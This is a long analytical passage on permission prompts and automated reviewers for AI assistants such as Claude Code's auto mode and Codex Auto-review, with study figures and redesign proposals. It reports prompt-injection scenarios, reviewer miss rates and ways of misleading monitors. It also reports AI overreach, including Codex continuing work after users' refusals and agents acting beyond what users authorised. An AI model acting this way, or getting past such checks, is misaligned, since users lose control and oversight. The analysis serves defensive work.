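Fatigue may not explain the figures, since some of these users may have been working in a sandbox, where prompts add less protection, and others may have wanted to work faster. But Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, to bypass the checks. Claude Code now ignores the broadest rules while its automated reviewer is on, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

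Other people decide too little in advance. Yan's participants mostly set their rules to "ask" and then approved much of the overreach. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22% refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time.

Refusals can also be too narrow. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to refuse an entire approach, such as anything that requires their password, as well as a single action, such as one attempt to read the password file.

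### Predicting what the user would choose

If a user's choices are consistent, software might learn to make them for her. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had about 200 people decide what data an imaginary assistant could share in situations such as booking travel or filing taxes. They trained a system to predict the decisions people had marked as "always share" or "never share". It combined a language model, which was given some of a person's earlier choices, with the method shopping sites use to recommend products, which looks for people with similar preferences.

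The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but always predicting that people would allow sharing would have been right 69% of the time. When the system had no data on a person's earlier choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. Data on the person's choices in one to four earlier tasks raised it to 77.7%.

Accuracy also improves if the system answers only when it is confident and leaves the rest to the user:

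| | Share of requests answered | Accuracy | Requests answered, out of 60 | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 85.1% | 60 | About 9 |
| Answers only when confident | 25.9% | 94.4% | About 16 | About 1 |

The last two columns assume the same rates would hold for the invented user with sixty prompts. The cautious version makes far fewer mistakes, but with it she would still have to answer about 44 of the prompts herself.

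When the system answered every request, it approved 15.2% of those that people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. It was often too cautious about sensitive data, refusing 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people had been willing to grant. A user might accept that if a refusal only meant she had to decide for herself.

A more serious problem is that "correct" here means matching the person's choice, which may not be safe. Wu and colleagues found that 97% of participants agreed at least once to share data the task didn't need. When people wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system trained on such choices could learn to accept the false hotel request too.

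These participants had also just answered questions about privacy and seen warnings that the assistant might make mistakes. Approvals from a tired user at the end of a busy day are probably worse data to learn from. A system that approved everything for Claude Code's users would predict their choices with 97% accuracy but block no harmful actions.

Wu and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and say that users should be able to correct it and revoke permissions. Michael and Roesner found two other proposed systems that update their rules based on the user's decisions but give her no way to prevent or reverse the updates. In such a system, one careless approval could affect many later decisions.

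### Making requests easier to ignore

A product can also keep a request but make it less intrusive. When a website asks to send notifications and the user seems unlikely to agree, Chrome shows a small label beside the address bar instead of opening the usual box. The website doesn't get permission unless the user clicks the label to allow notifications.

*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with 40 million Chrome users. The quieter design reduced the denial rate by 22.5% on desktop and 30% on Android, so people had fewer unwanted requests to dismiss. The grant rate fell by only 3.7% and 5% respectively, which suggests that most people who wanted notifications could still get them.

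At first Chrome quieted few notification requests, mainly those from websites that almost everyone refused and those to users who had refused three times in a row. Google then trained a model to predict whether a user would agree, based mostly on how they had answered recent prompts. The model doesn't assess whether the request is harmful. In June 2023 Chrome applied it to 43% of notification requests on desktop computers and quieted 96% of those.

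When the model predicted that a user wouldn't agree to a request, it was right more than 99% of the time. But some of this accuracy may be self-fulfilling, because people can't agree to a request they don't see. In a survey of 13,100 users, 51% said they hadn't noticed the quieted request. Still, 84% found quieting at least moderately helpful, and only 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it.

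This works for notifications because people usually don't want them and a website can normally do without them, so ignoring the request is safe. But people approve most of an assistant's requests, and the task may stop until they do. If an assistant used Chrome's method, a user who missed the small label would come back from lunch to find her flight still unbooked.

Quiet requests would suit optional extras better, like the airport lounge pass in Yan's study. An assistant could list these ideas for the user to look at later, and if she never opened the list, she would not get the pass.

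### What products offered in 2026

Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals with five commercial assistants, which they tried out in May and June 2026. They checked whether each proposal required little work from the user, defined its rules precisely, and enforced them with ordinary software, which, unlike a language model, gives the same answer every time. None fully achieved all three. Twelve aimed to reduce the user's work, and five of those also enforced their rules without AI. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

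The commercial products were better at letting users change permissions, but they tended to ask either constantly or hardly at all. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked every time an action needed permission, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permissions to set, and the assistant opened Gmail without asking. Codex let users hand decisions to an automated reviewer, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

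Withdrawing a permission could also be difficult. When a user let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the access and could use it again if she reopened it, although new sessions started without it. The only ways the researchers found to revoke the access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

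Michael and Roesner could only study these products from the outside, and the products change quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

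## Letting a model review the actions

Rules and sandboxes reduce prompts by settling decisions before the assistant starts work. An automated reviewer decides on each action as it comes up, so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced one as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for new interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

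### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes each action through a fixed order, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

1. The software checks the user's standing rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt.
2. It allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review those edits later in the project's version history.
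3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including typed commands, web requests and calls to connected tools. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the software tells the assistant to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The user gets prompts again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Once she approves the prompted action, the reviewer takes over again.

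### Why the reviewer doesn't read the explanation

The reviewer works mainly from the user's messages and the assistant's actions. The software removes the assistant's explanations of its actions and the contents of any files, emails or web pages the assistant read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the assistant can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user has already agreed.

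This removes the persuasive part of a deniable request. In the hotel example, a reviewer built this way would receive only the user's original request and an action that sends four private files to an address she never mentioned. Only her own words could justify allowing it. The thief's email is also withheld, so it can't influence the reviewer directly, though it may already have influenced the assistant. A separate check scans outside content before the assistant reads it and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

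In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer caught less overreach when it was also given the assistant's messages and the content the assistant had read. A reviewer given only the actions missed the fewest harmful ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage is that the reviewer can't check a true explanation either. If the real hotel had emailed to ask for a passport scan, the reviewer would have no record of it. Claude Code now uses ordinary software to collect some of the missing facts. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved work runs, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer, which then doesn't have to rely on the assistant's account.

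### What the second look gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic published the reviewer's false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocked, and its false-negative rate, the share of harmful actions it let through. The harmless actions were 10,000 real ones from its employees' sessions. The harmful ones were 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 simulated attempts to send private data to outsiders.

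| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of every 10,000 harmless actions, the filter blocks 850. The second look clears 810 of them and leaves 40 blocked. Because it reviews only actions the filter has blocked, the second look can reduce false positives but can't catch harmful actions the filter missed, and it may approve some that the filter caught.

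The trade-off looks good when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 500 is harmful, or 20 in 10,000. The filter alone would stop about 19 harmful actions and 848 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. With the second look, the reviewer would stop about 17 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so about 30% of its blocks would be correct. The second look would therefore let through about two more harmful actions but prevent about 800 mistaken blocks.

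The 17% figure is rough because it comes from about nine misses out of 52. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

The limit of three blocks matters because an assistant can try again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts are less independent, since a reviewer that has blocked one version of an action will probably block a similar one. When the assistant reaches the limit and the user is prompted again, the action she is asked to approve is much more likely than usual to be harmful. She may not be more careful, because in Yan's study people with an automated reviewer blocked no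 more overreach than people who saw every action.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one, the user had asked the assistant to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic calls such requests and approvals "approval-shaped evidence".

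This is similar to a deniable request. The reviewer approves an action because something the user wrote fits what the assistant is doing, just as a person approves the hotel request because the explanation fits what she is doing. Neither checks whether those words cover the specific action. Removing the assistant's explanations doesn't solve the problem, because here the excuse comes from the user. If she had written "send the hotel whatever it needs", her own message would have given the reviewer a reason to approve the thief's request.

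Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The written rules are strict. According to Anthropic, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting shared history, but a message that names that exact action does. The model applied the rule incorrectly.

The reviewer's rules forbid a few kinds of action even when the user consents. The reviewer can never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself. This removes the judgment that the reviewer gets wrong, but it also blocks users who really do consent. If the same rule covered identity documents, a user whose hotel needed her passport would have to send the scan herself.

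Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the assistant shouldn't upload code changes, the reviewer should block uploads until the user lifts the limit. But the software doesn't store the limit as a rule, so the limit is lost if the software removes that message when shortening a conversation that has grown too long. Users can avoid this by setting a standing rule that forbids uploads.

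### Results since March

For Anthropic's August announcement, the British AI safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into real programming sessions. Anthropic used the attacks that succeeded to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is good evidence that the reviewer had improved generally and hadn't just been fitted to Apollo's examples.

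In Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection tests, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded with auto mode on. This is mostly evidence about the models rather than the reviewer, because the success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks off. That would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was higher, and fell from 19.03% without OpenAI's reviewer to 5.83% with it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

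Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested. Flagging and users' choice of mode affect this comparison, and selection may also matter because the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The grading may also be unreliable. A model judged how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, which is close to the judgment the reviewer most often gets wrong. If the grader also mistook vague requests for consent, it would have treated some actions as authorized when the reviewer had wrongly allowed them, making auto mode look safer than it was.

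Anthropic also cites Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, as evidence that the reviewer is effective. Mistaken blocks alone could produce that figure, because with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

All of these results are about programming, although Anthropic has since extended automated review to most Claude apps. Claude's browser extension has a similar option, "Automatically approve". Anthropic says this option checks for data theft and prompt injection, and returns to step-by-step permission after repeated blocks. It says outside security experts also tried to get dangerous actions past this check. None of the rates above measures how often the check would stop an assistant from emailing someone's bank statements to a stranger.

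### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
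- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This figure measures convenience, since users probably approved some of those requests by reflex. On invented test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data.

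OpenAI made a different choice about what the reviewer may read. *Auto-review* says the reviewer's input includes the assistant's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts. It could therefore check whether a hotel had really asked for a passport, but it could also read a thief's explanation and be misled by it. The Trajectory Labs results can't show which design is better, because the assistants ran on different models and only OpenAI's reviewer faced many attacks that got past the model.

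Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but this allows only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again.

Trębacz and colleagues report that people and models testing the system found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that the system isn't a defence against an assistant that deliberately hides its intentions, because such an assistant could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

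### Independent tests found many more misses

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that sell these systems or from testers they worked with. Two academic studies were much less favourable.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a test built from 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine computer maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stored files. One request was only "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", while similar jobs nearby belonged to other people. Claude Code attempted 142 actions that affected something the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a false-negative rate of 81.0%.

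Of those 115 misses, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode never sends to the reviewer. The assistant often couldn't find the usual command, so it edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items instead. The reviewer examined 91 of the unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it examined. With auto mode, 32.8% of the tasks ended safely and successfully, compared with 29.7% without it. The difference is four tasks out of 128, which could easily be chance.

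Ji and colleagues stress that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests close to the boundary of what the user had authorised. They also ran each request only once, with the version available in April 2026. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions, and without this type of task the overall miss rate would have been 64%. The reviewer's design may partly explain why that is still high. The reviewer would often need the results of the assistant's searches to know that a job belongs to someone else, but the software removes those results to protect the reviewer from persuasion.

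*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested a different weakness, which is that a command can name a program without showing what it does. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Under auto mode, 62.7% of 102 tasks with harm hidden this way ended in harm, compared with 14.8% of a broader set of 682 tasks. The assistant and the reviewer both ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so these rates don't show how auto mode performs with Anthropic's models.

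Their alternative runs each command in an isolated copy, records what changes, and gives the reviewer that record. If the reviewer blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state. When this replaced auto mode's own reviewer inside Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks. The method blocked only 2% of otherwise identical tasks in which the program was harmless. It can't take back a sent email, but a record of changes is less necessary there because the action itself lists the recipient and attachments.

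Together with the earlier tests, AmPermBench suggests which harmful actions Anthropic's reviewer tends to miss:

| What the reviewer had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Simulated data theft | 5.7% |
| Apollo's invented attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, in the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Real overreach | 17% |
| Actions beyond an ambiguous request | 70.3% |

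The tests used different versions of the reviewer, so small differences in their results mean little. But the reviewer seems to do well when an action would be dangerous no matter who asked for it, and badly when the harm depends on exactly what the user meant. The false hotel request has features of both cases, because sending bank statements to a stranger looks like data theft, but the user did ask the assistant to deal with the hotel.

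### What the user no longer sees

With automated review, users also know less about what their assistants are doing. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four sessions at once, and left one working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Auto mode also encourages the assistant to continue without asking clarifying questions, which might have resolved some of the ambiguity that the reviewer handles badly. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, but not harmful ones that the reviewer allowed.

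Auto mode adds a check for users who used to approve everything without reading it, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully.

Letting a model review the actions also changes who can blame whom. If the reviewer lets the assistant send the bank statements, the company has no record of the user approving that action, but it can say that she let a model decide. One engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", which is harder to accept when no one asked you to approve the action.

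### Where Anthropic still wants a person to decide

The Gusto engineer checks each action by hand when a session touches live systems, following Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to such systems. A manager at the health company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells the university's staff and students to use manual approval for sensitive accounts and for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or making a purchase.

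A user can follow this advice and stay in auto mode by writing a rule that forces a prompt for certain actions. But the software checks such rules first, so the prompt replaces the model's review of those actions instead of adding to it. If she then approves the prompt by reflex, neither she nor the model will have reviewed the most dangerous actions.

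## Making the remaining prompts harder to approve by reflex

Some requests have to go to the user, because only she knows whether she wants a hotel to have her passport scan. Designers have tried many ways to stop people approving such requests without thinking, but most of the evidence comes from software installers, phone apps and sign-in screens, and only a little from AI assistants. Even a design that gets users to pay attention won't help them if a harmful request looks innocent.

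### Warnings that change their appearance

People stop looking at a message partly because it matches the one they remember, so a message that keeps changing should hold their attention longer. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tested this in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), using "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. They measured brain activity in one experiment and mouse movements in another, and in both, people habituated substantially less to the changing warnings than to ordinary ones.

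Brain activity and mouse movements are signs of attention, which doesn't always lead to a safer choice. But varying the warnings did lead to safer choices in the three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues. They made 16 versions of the permission warning, half of them animated, and rotated each student in one group through four of them every four days. These students kept rejecting more risky apps than students whose warnings always looked the same.

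The changing warnings also became less effective over time, but more slowly. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% if the warnings looked the same and by about 1.2% if they changed. The students saw about 70 warnings in three weeks, while a user with sixty prompts a day would pass that total on the second day. If the number of warnings matters more than the number of days, the benefit could fade within a week. Elangovan and colleagues, who showed people flags on chatbot answers for about a week, say that only longer trials can show whether people keep paying attention once a tool is no longer new.

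Varying a prompt's appearance adds no clicks, but it means users can't recognise a genuine prompt by its usual look. No one has shown that it makes users less likely to approve an assistant's permission requests by reflex.

### Making people handle the key fact

A more forceful design disables the "allow" button until the user has done something with the most important text. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several versions in *Your Attention Please*. One made people swipe the mouse across the text, another made them retype it, and others revealed the text gradually or imposed a delay. People could always refuse immediately.

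One of their experiments used a prompt similar to an assistant's permission prompt. While participants were doing what they thought was a review of online games, a window that appeared to come from their own computer asked them to grant a game a permission. Some were asked for a harmless one (storing a website cookie), and others were asked for access to every file on the computer.

| Design | Granted the harmless permission | Granted access to all files |
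|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window | 57% (47 of 82) | 51% (41 of 81) |
| Moving highlight and ten-second delay | 24% (8 of 34) | 19% (7 of 37) |
| Moving highlight and swipe | 49% (17 of 35) | 30% (10 of 33) |
| Retyping the permission | 23% (7 of 30) | 7% (2 of 28) |

The delay reduced approvals of dangerous and harmless permissions by about the same amount, so it seems to have put people off without helping them tell the two apart. Retyping helped, but more than three-quarters of the people who had to retype a harmless permission didn't grant it. The groups were also small. Only retyping did reliably better than the ordinary window, and only when the researchers left out people who had granted the dangerous permission but could say afterwards what it was.

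Some people notice a danger and go ahead anyway. In a larger experiment, 96 people had to retype the misspelled name of a suspicious software publisher before they could install its program. Thirty-one installed it, and 23 of them later correctly identified the suspicious name. In pilot tests, people who went ahead anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A user who knows that a model also checks her assistant's actions might reason the same way.

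To test habituation, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people dismiss copies of the same window as fast as they could. Each window had a line of text that showed only a running count, until it changed to tell people to press "no" to finish early. With the ordinary window, 14% pressed "no" the first time this message appeared. Printing the line in yellow on black raised this to 20% at most, although the same colours had worked surprisingly well on people seeing them for the first time. Designs that delayed people or made them interact with the text raised it to between 44% and 74%. Making people retype the text had the highest rate, though some of them may have pressed "no" because they were tired of retyping.

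Everyone in that experiment had already seen many windows, so it couldn't show whether the designs lost their effect with repetition. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, answered this in 2014 by varying how many windows came before the change. They found no decline for the two designs that made people interact with the text. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with the ordinary window and the swipe:

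| Windows seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The percentages are the shares of people who noticed the change at once. Swiping beat the ordinary window both times, but in the replication its effect fell by 18 percentage points, more than chance would usually produce with about 90 people in each group. The claim that swiping resists habituation is therefore doubtful, though swiping still more than doubled the share who noticed after 20 windows. By then a swipe window took people about 4.7 seconds and an ordinary one 2.0. At sixty prompts a day, the difference adds up to less than three minutes.

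Busse and colleagues also ran a version in which participants could build up a 50-cent bonus but lost all of it if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. Their share of wrong answers was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than that of people with no bonus. This supports the suspicion that people in other experiments, including Anthropic's testers, were careless partly because they had nothing to lose.

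The closest test with AI assistants is Li and colleagues' interrupting alert. People only had to acknowledge it, and they still missed most of the attacks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots, with reflection questions that some participants had to answer and others could dismiss, but it targets manipulation in conversation rather than permission prompts.

### Limits on asking again

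A user who has already read and refused a request may still approve it when it reappears, just to stop the notifications. Number matching, Microsoft's main remedy for floods of sign-in requests, prevents her from approving with a tap alone by also requiring the number shown on the login screen. With a two-digit number, a random guess would succeed about one time in a hundred. Number matching adds a few seconds to every genuine login, and it fails if the attacker talks her into entering the right number.

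Number matching doesn't transfer well to AI assistants. When an assistant asks to send files, the user did start the task, and the number would be on her own screen beside the request, so copying it would prove only that she was looking at the screen. Making her supply something the requester doesn't control would be more useful. For example, she could pick the hotel from her own contacts, which wouldn't include a thief's address. However, they also wouldn't include the address of a hotel she had never used before.

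A limit on how often an assistant can ask would work on any kind of request, in the same way as the waiting periods proposed for cookies. But an honest assistant that lost its connection would sometimes have to wait before asking again.

The limit has to apply to what the action would do, because otherwise the assistant could ask for the same thing in another form. If the user refuses to email the folder, the software could record that these files mustn't go to anyone new, by email or by a shared link, until she says otherwise. She might forget this and be puzzled weeks later when the assistant can't send her passport scan to a real hotel, so she would need a list of her refusals and a way to withdraw them.

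Refusing a request also leaves its source in place. A "deny and report" button could pause the assistant and start a search for the email or add-on responsible. Reports from many people can remove an attacker's plausible deniability. One request to send bank statements to an unknown address may be an assistant's mistake, but that is no longer believable when forty users report the same address in a week. Someone would have to sort through the reports, many of which would be about honest errors.

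Number matching comes from sign-in systems, lasting refusals from browsers and the report button from email. So far, the case for using them with assistants is based on reasoning rather than measurements.

### Showing what the action would do

Users approve a deniable request because the prompt gives the request's purpose but not its effect. Programming assistants have a related problem, since many of their prompts show a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

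Users may approve a harmful action even when the prompt describes it exactly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the full invoices into a report. The assistant then asks the user to approve sending the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so she could recognise the problem only by connecting the file's history with the limit she set at the start.

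Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
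| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last prompt showed the user's original instructions, the names of the file and recipient, and a single statement of what sending the file would do, given how the assistant had made it. Reviewers could open the evidence for that statement. The prompt didn't include a judgment on whether sending the file would break the user's rules.

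Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from organising it is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the organised prompt could plausibly have done anything from reducing harmful approvals by 20 percentage points to increasing them by four. Organising the information also didn't help when the harm depended on several earlier steps, where people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the organised version. Because half of the requests were harmful, reviewers had far more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary user has.

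The detailed prompt takes about 17 seconds longer than the short one, which costs a user who values her time at $60 an hour about 28 cents. She catches 76% of harmful requests with it, instead of 45%. If one request in 500 is harmful and approving it would cost her $200, the improvement is worth 12 cents per prompt. If a sandbox has already removed most of the harmless prompts and one in 80 is harmful, it is worth 77 cents. So a detailed prompt can be a waste of time until the product has cut the number of harmless prompts, even before counting the extra harmless requests she would refuse.

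### Taking the wording away from the assistant

Who writes the prompt matters as much as what it includes, because an attacker can manipulate the text if the assistant writes it. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) reports that companies told about this weakness have treated it as outside the threats they defend against.

Weng's remedy adapts a principle from digital signatures and banking called "what you see is what you sign". Suppose a bank customer pays her landlord from an infected computer. The screen may show the landlord's account number while the payment goes to a thief. If she confirms the payment on a separate device that displays the details of what it is about to authorise, she will see the thief's account number, because the infected computer can't change what that device shows.

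For an AI assistant, Weng calls the equivalent "consent integrity" and sets four conditions:

- A trusted component outside the assistant intercepts the action and writes the prompt from it, ignoring the assistant's description.
- The prompt includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data would go and whether the action would destroy anything.
- The assistant can't cover the prompt, alter it or answer it.
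- The approval is valid only for that exact action.

This is harder than in banking because a payment is easy to understand and a computer command often isn't. When the component can't work out what a command does, it should tell the user so instead of presenting the command as safe.

Weng built the part that analyses commands and tested it on two public collections. Of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary tools, 10.0% ran without a prompt, all of them through tools the prototype trusted. Of 28,798 examples of normal use, the prototype marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool wasn't on its trusted list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed attacks. For programming, this approach could therefore bring back the many prompts that made users careless. The prototype also relies on the assistant being unable to bypass the component or fake its prompts, but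 doesn't enforce this. The evaluation involved no people.

Email is more like a bank payment, because the tool call already lists the recipient and the attachments. The weak point is the attachments' contents. A file named "booking form" could hold account numbers that the assistant copied from a bank statement, so the component would need a record of where the contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such a record, and it detected 89.2% of 120 harmful steps. For the other 13, the user would have seen a prompt that lacked the crucial fact, after learning to rely on such prompts. When the monitor blocked actions itself instead of informing a person, it cut the rate of harmful outcomes for one assistant from 43.3% to 5.0%. If a user has stated a clear limit, having software enforce it may therefore be better than asking her about each possible violation.

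### Cheaper checks and time to undo

A user who trusts her assistant too much may read an accurate prompt and still assume the assistant knows best. A warning gives her a reason to check, but checking also has to be easy. In the earlier example of an alert that was right one time in ten, a five-minute check was worthwhile only if she had more than a 25% chance of spotting the problem. If previews of the files and a link to the original email cut the check to 15 seconds, a chance of just over 1% would be enough.

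Easy checks can also give people false confidence. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display that helped people find an assistant's errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong. A user who glances at thumbnails of four documents may feel that she has checked the documents themselves.

An undo period helps people who realise their mistake just after approving something. The software could hold each approved email for 30 seconds, as some email programs already do. In one of the visual-search experiments, most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so users might catch some reflex approvals in the same way. But a user who still believes the hotel needs her bank statements has no reason to press "undo". Holding sensitive files for an hour would give her more time to think, though it would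 also delay files sent to legitimate recipients.

### Test prompts

Software could also occasionally show the user a fake request that she should refuse. If she approved it, the software would only tell her about the mistake. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. These tests would make suspicious requests less rare and correct the overconfidence of people who have missed attacks without knowing it.

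The tests would have to be frequent, though. With sixty prompts a day, one test a week makes only one prompt in 420 suspicious. That is rarer than the tools in the hardest version of the search experiment, where people missed 30% of them. If the product had already cut the prompts to ten a day, a weekly test would make one in 70 suspicious.

A costly mistake may make people slightly more careful. In the bonus experiment by Busse and colleagues, people who lost more money on their first mistake complied a little more often afterwards. But careful people would also have built up a larger bonus before their first mistake, so the loss itself may not have changed anyone's behaviour.

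Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session of a study with 1,053 testers to measure how well people review an AI assistant's requests. The study wasn't designed to find out whether regular tests like this would keep users alert.

Tests can also do harm. A user who is reprimanded for failing one may become anxious and refuse requests she should approve. If she went from refusing 3% of harmless prompts to refusing 20%, she would block about 12 useful actions a day instead of two, and would probably soon switch the prompts off. Blame is especially unfair if the prompt didn't contain the information she needed. Once users know about the tests, some may approve a real attack because they assume it is another test.

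### The hotel request, redesigned

The original prompt in the running example read "Forward four files to this address, because the hotel needs them." A better version might look like this:

> Send 4 private files to an address you have never written to?
>
> - To: the full email address
> - Files: passport scan, tenancy contract, 2 bank statements (with a preview of each)
> - What you asked for: "Handle today's email and travel"
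> - Undo: you can cancel for 30 seconds, but can't get the files back after that
> - The assistant's reason (unchecked): the hotel needs these to confirm the booking
>
> Buttons: "Don't send", "Don't send, and report", "Choose files to send"

The trusted component writes the whole prompt except the assistant's reason. The prompt opens with the effect because a thief who invents a purpose still can't change whether the user has written to an address before. The component checks this in her sent mail. It shouldn't compare the address with the one on her booking confirmation, because the thief's email may be a fake confirmation.

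Listing and previewing every file makes it harder to look at the passport scan and miss the bank statements. The prompt includes her own instruction so she can see that she never mentioned sending documents. The assistant's reason is labeled and comes last, because it may be true and she can still compare it with the files. The prompt doesn't recommend an answer, and neither did the prompts in Yan's study.

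The user has to select each file she wants to send, rather than click a single "allow" button. This makes her handle the key fact, much as swiping or retyping does. It also lets her send an honest hotel the passport scan without the other files. If she chooses "Don't send", the refusal covers these files and any new recipient for the rest of the task. The window should look quite different from routine prompts and notifications, so that her habit of dismissing those is less likely to carry over. Its design can stay the same every time, because she should rarely see it.

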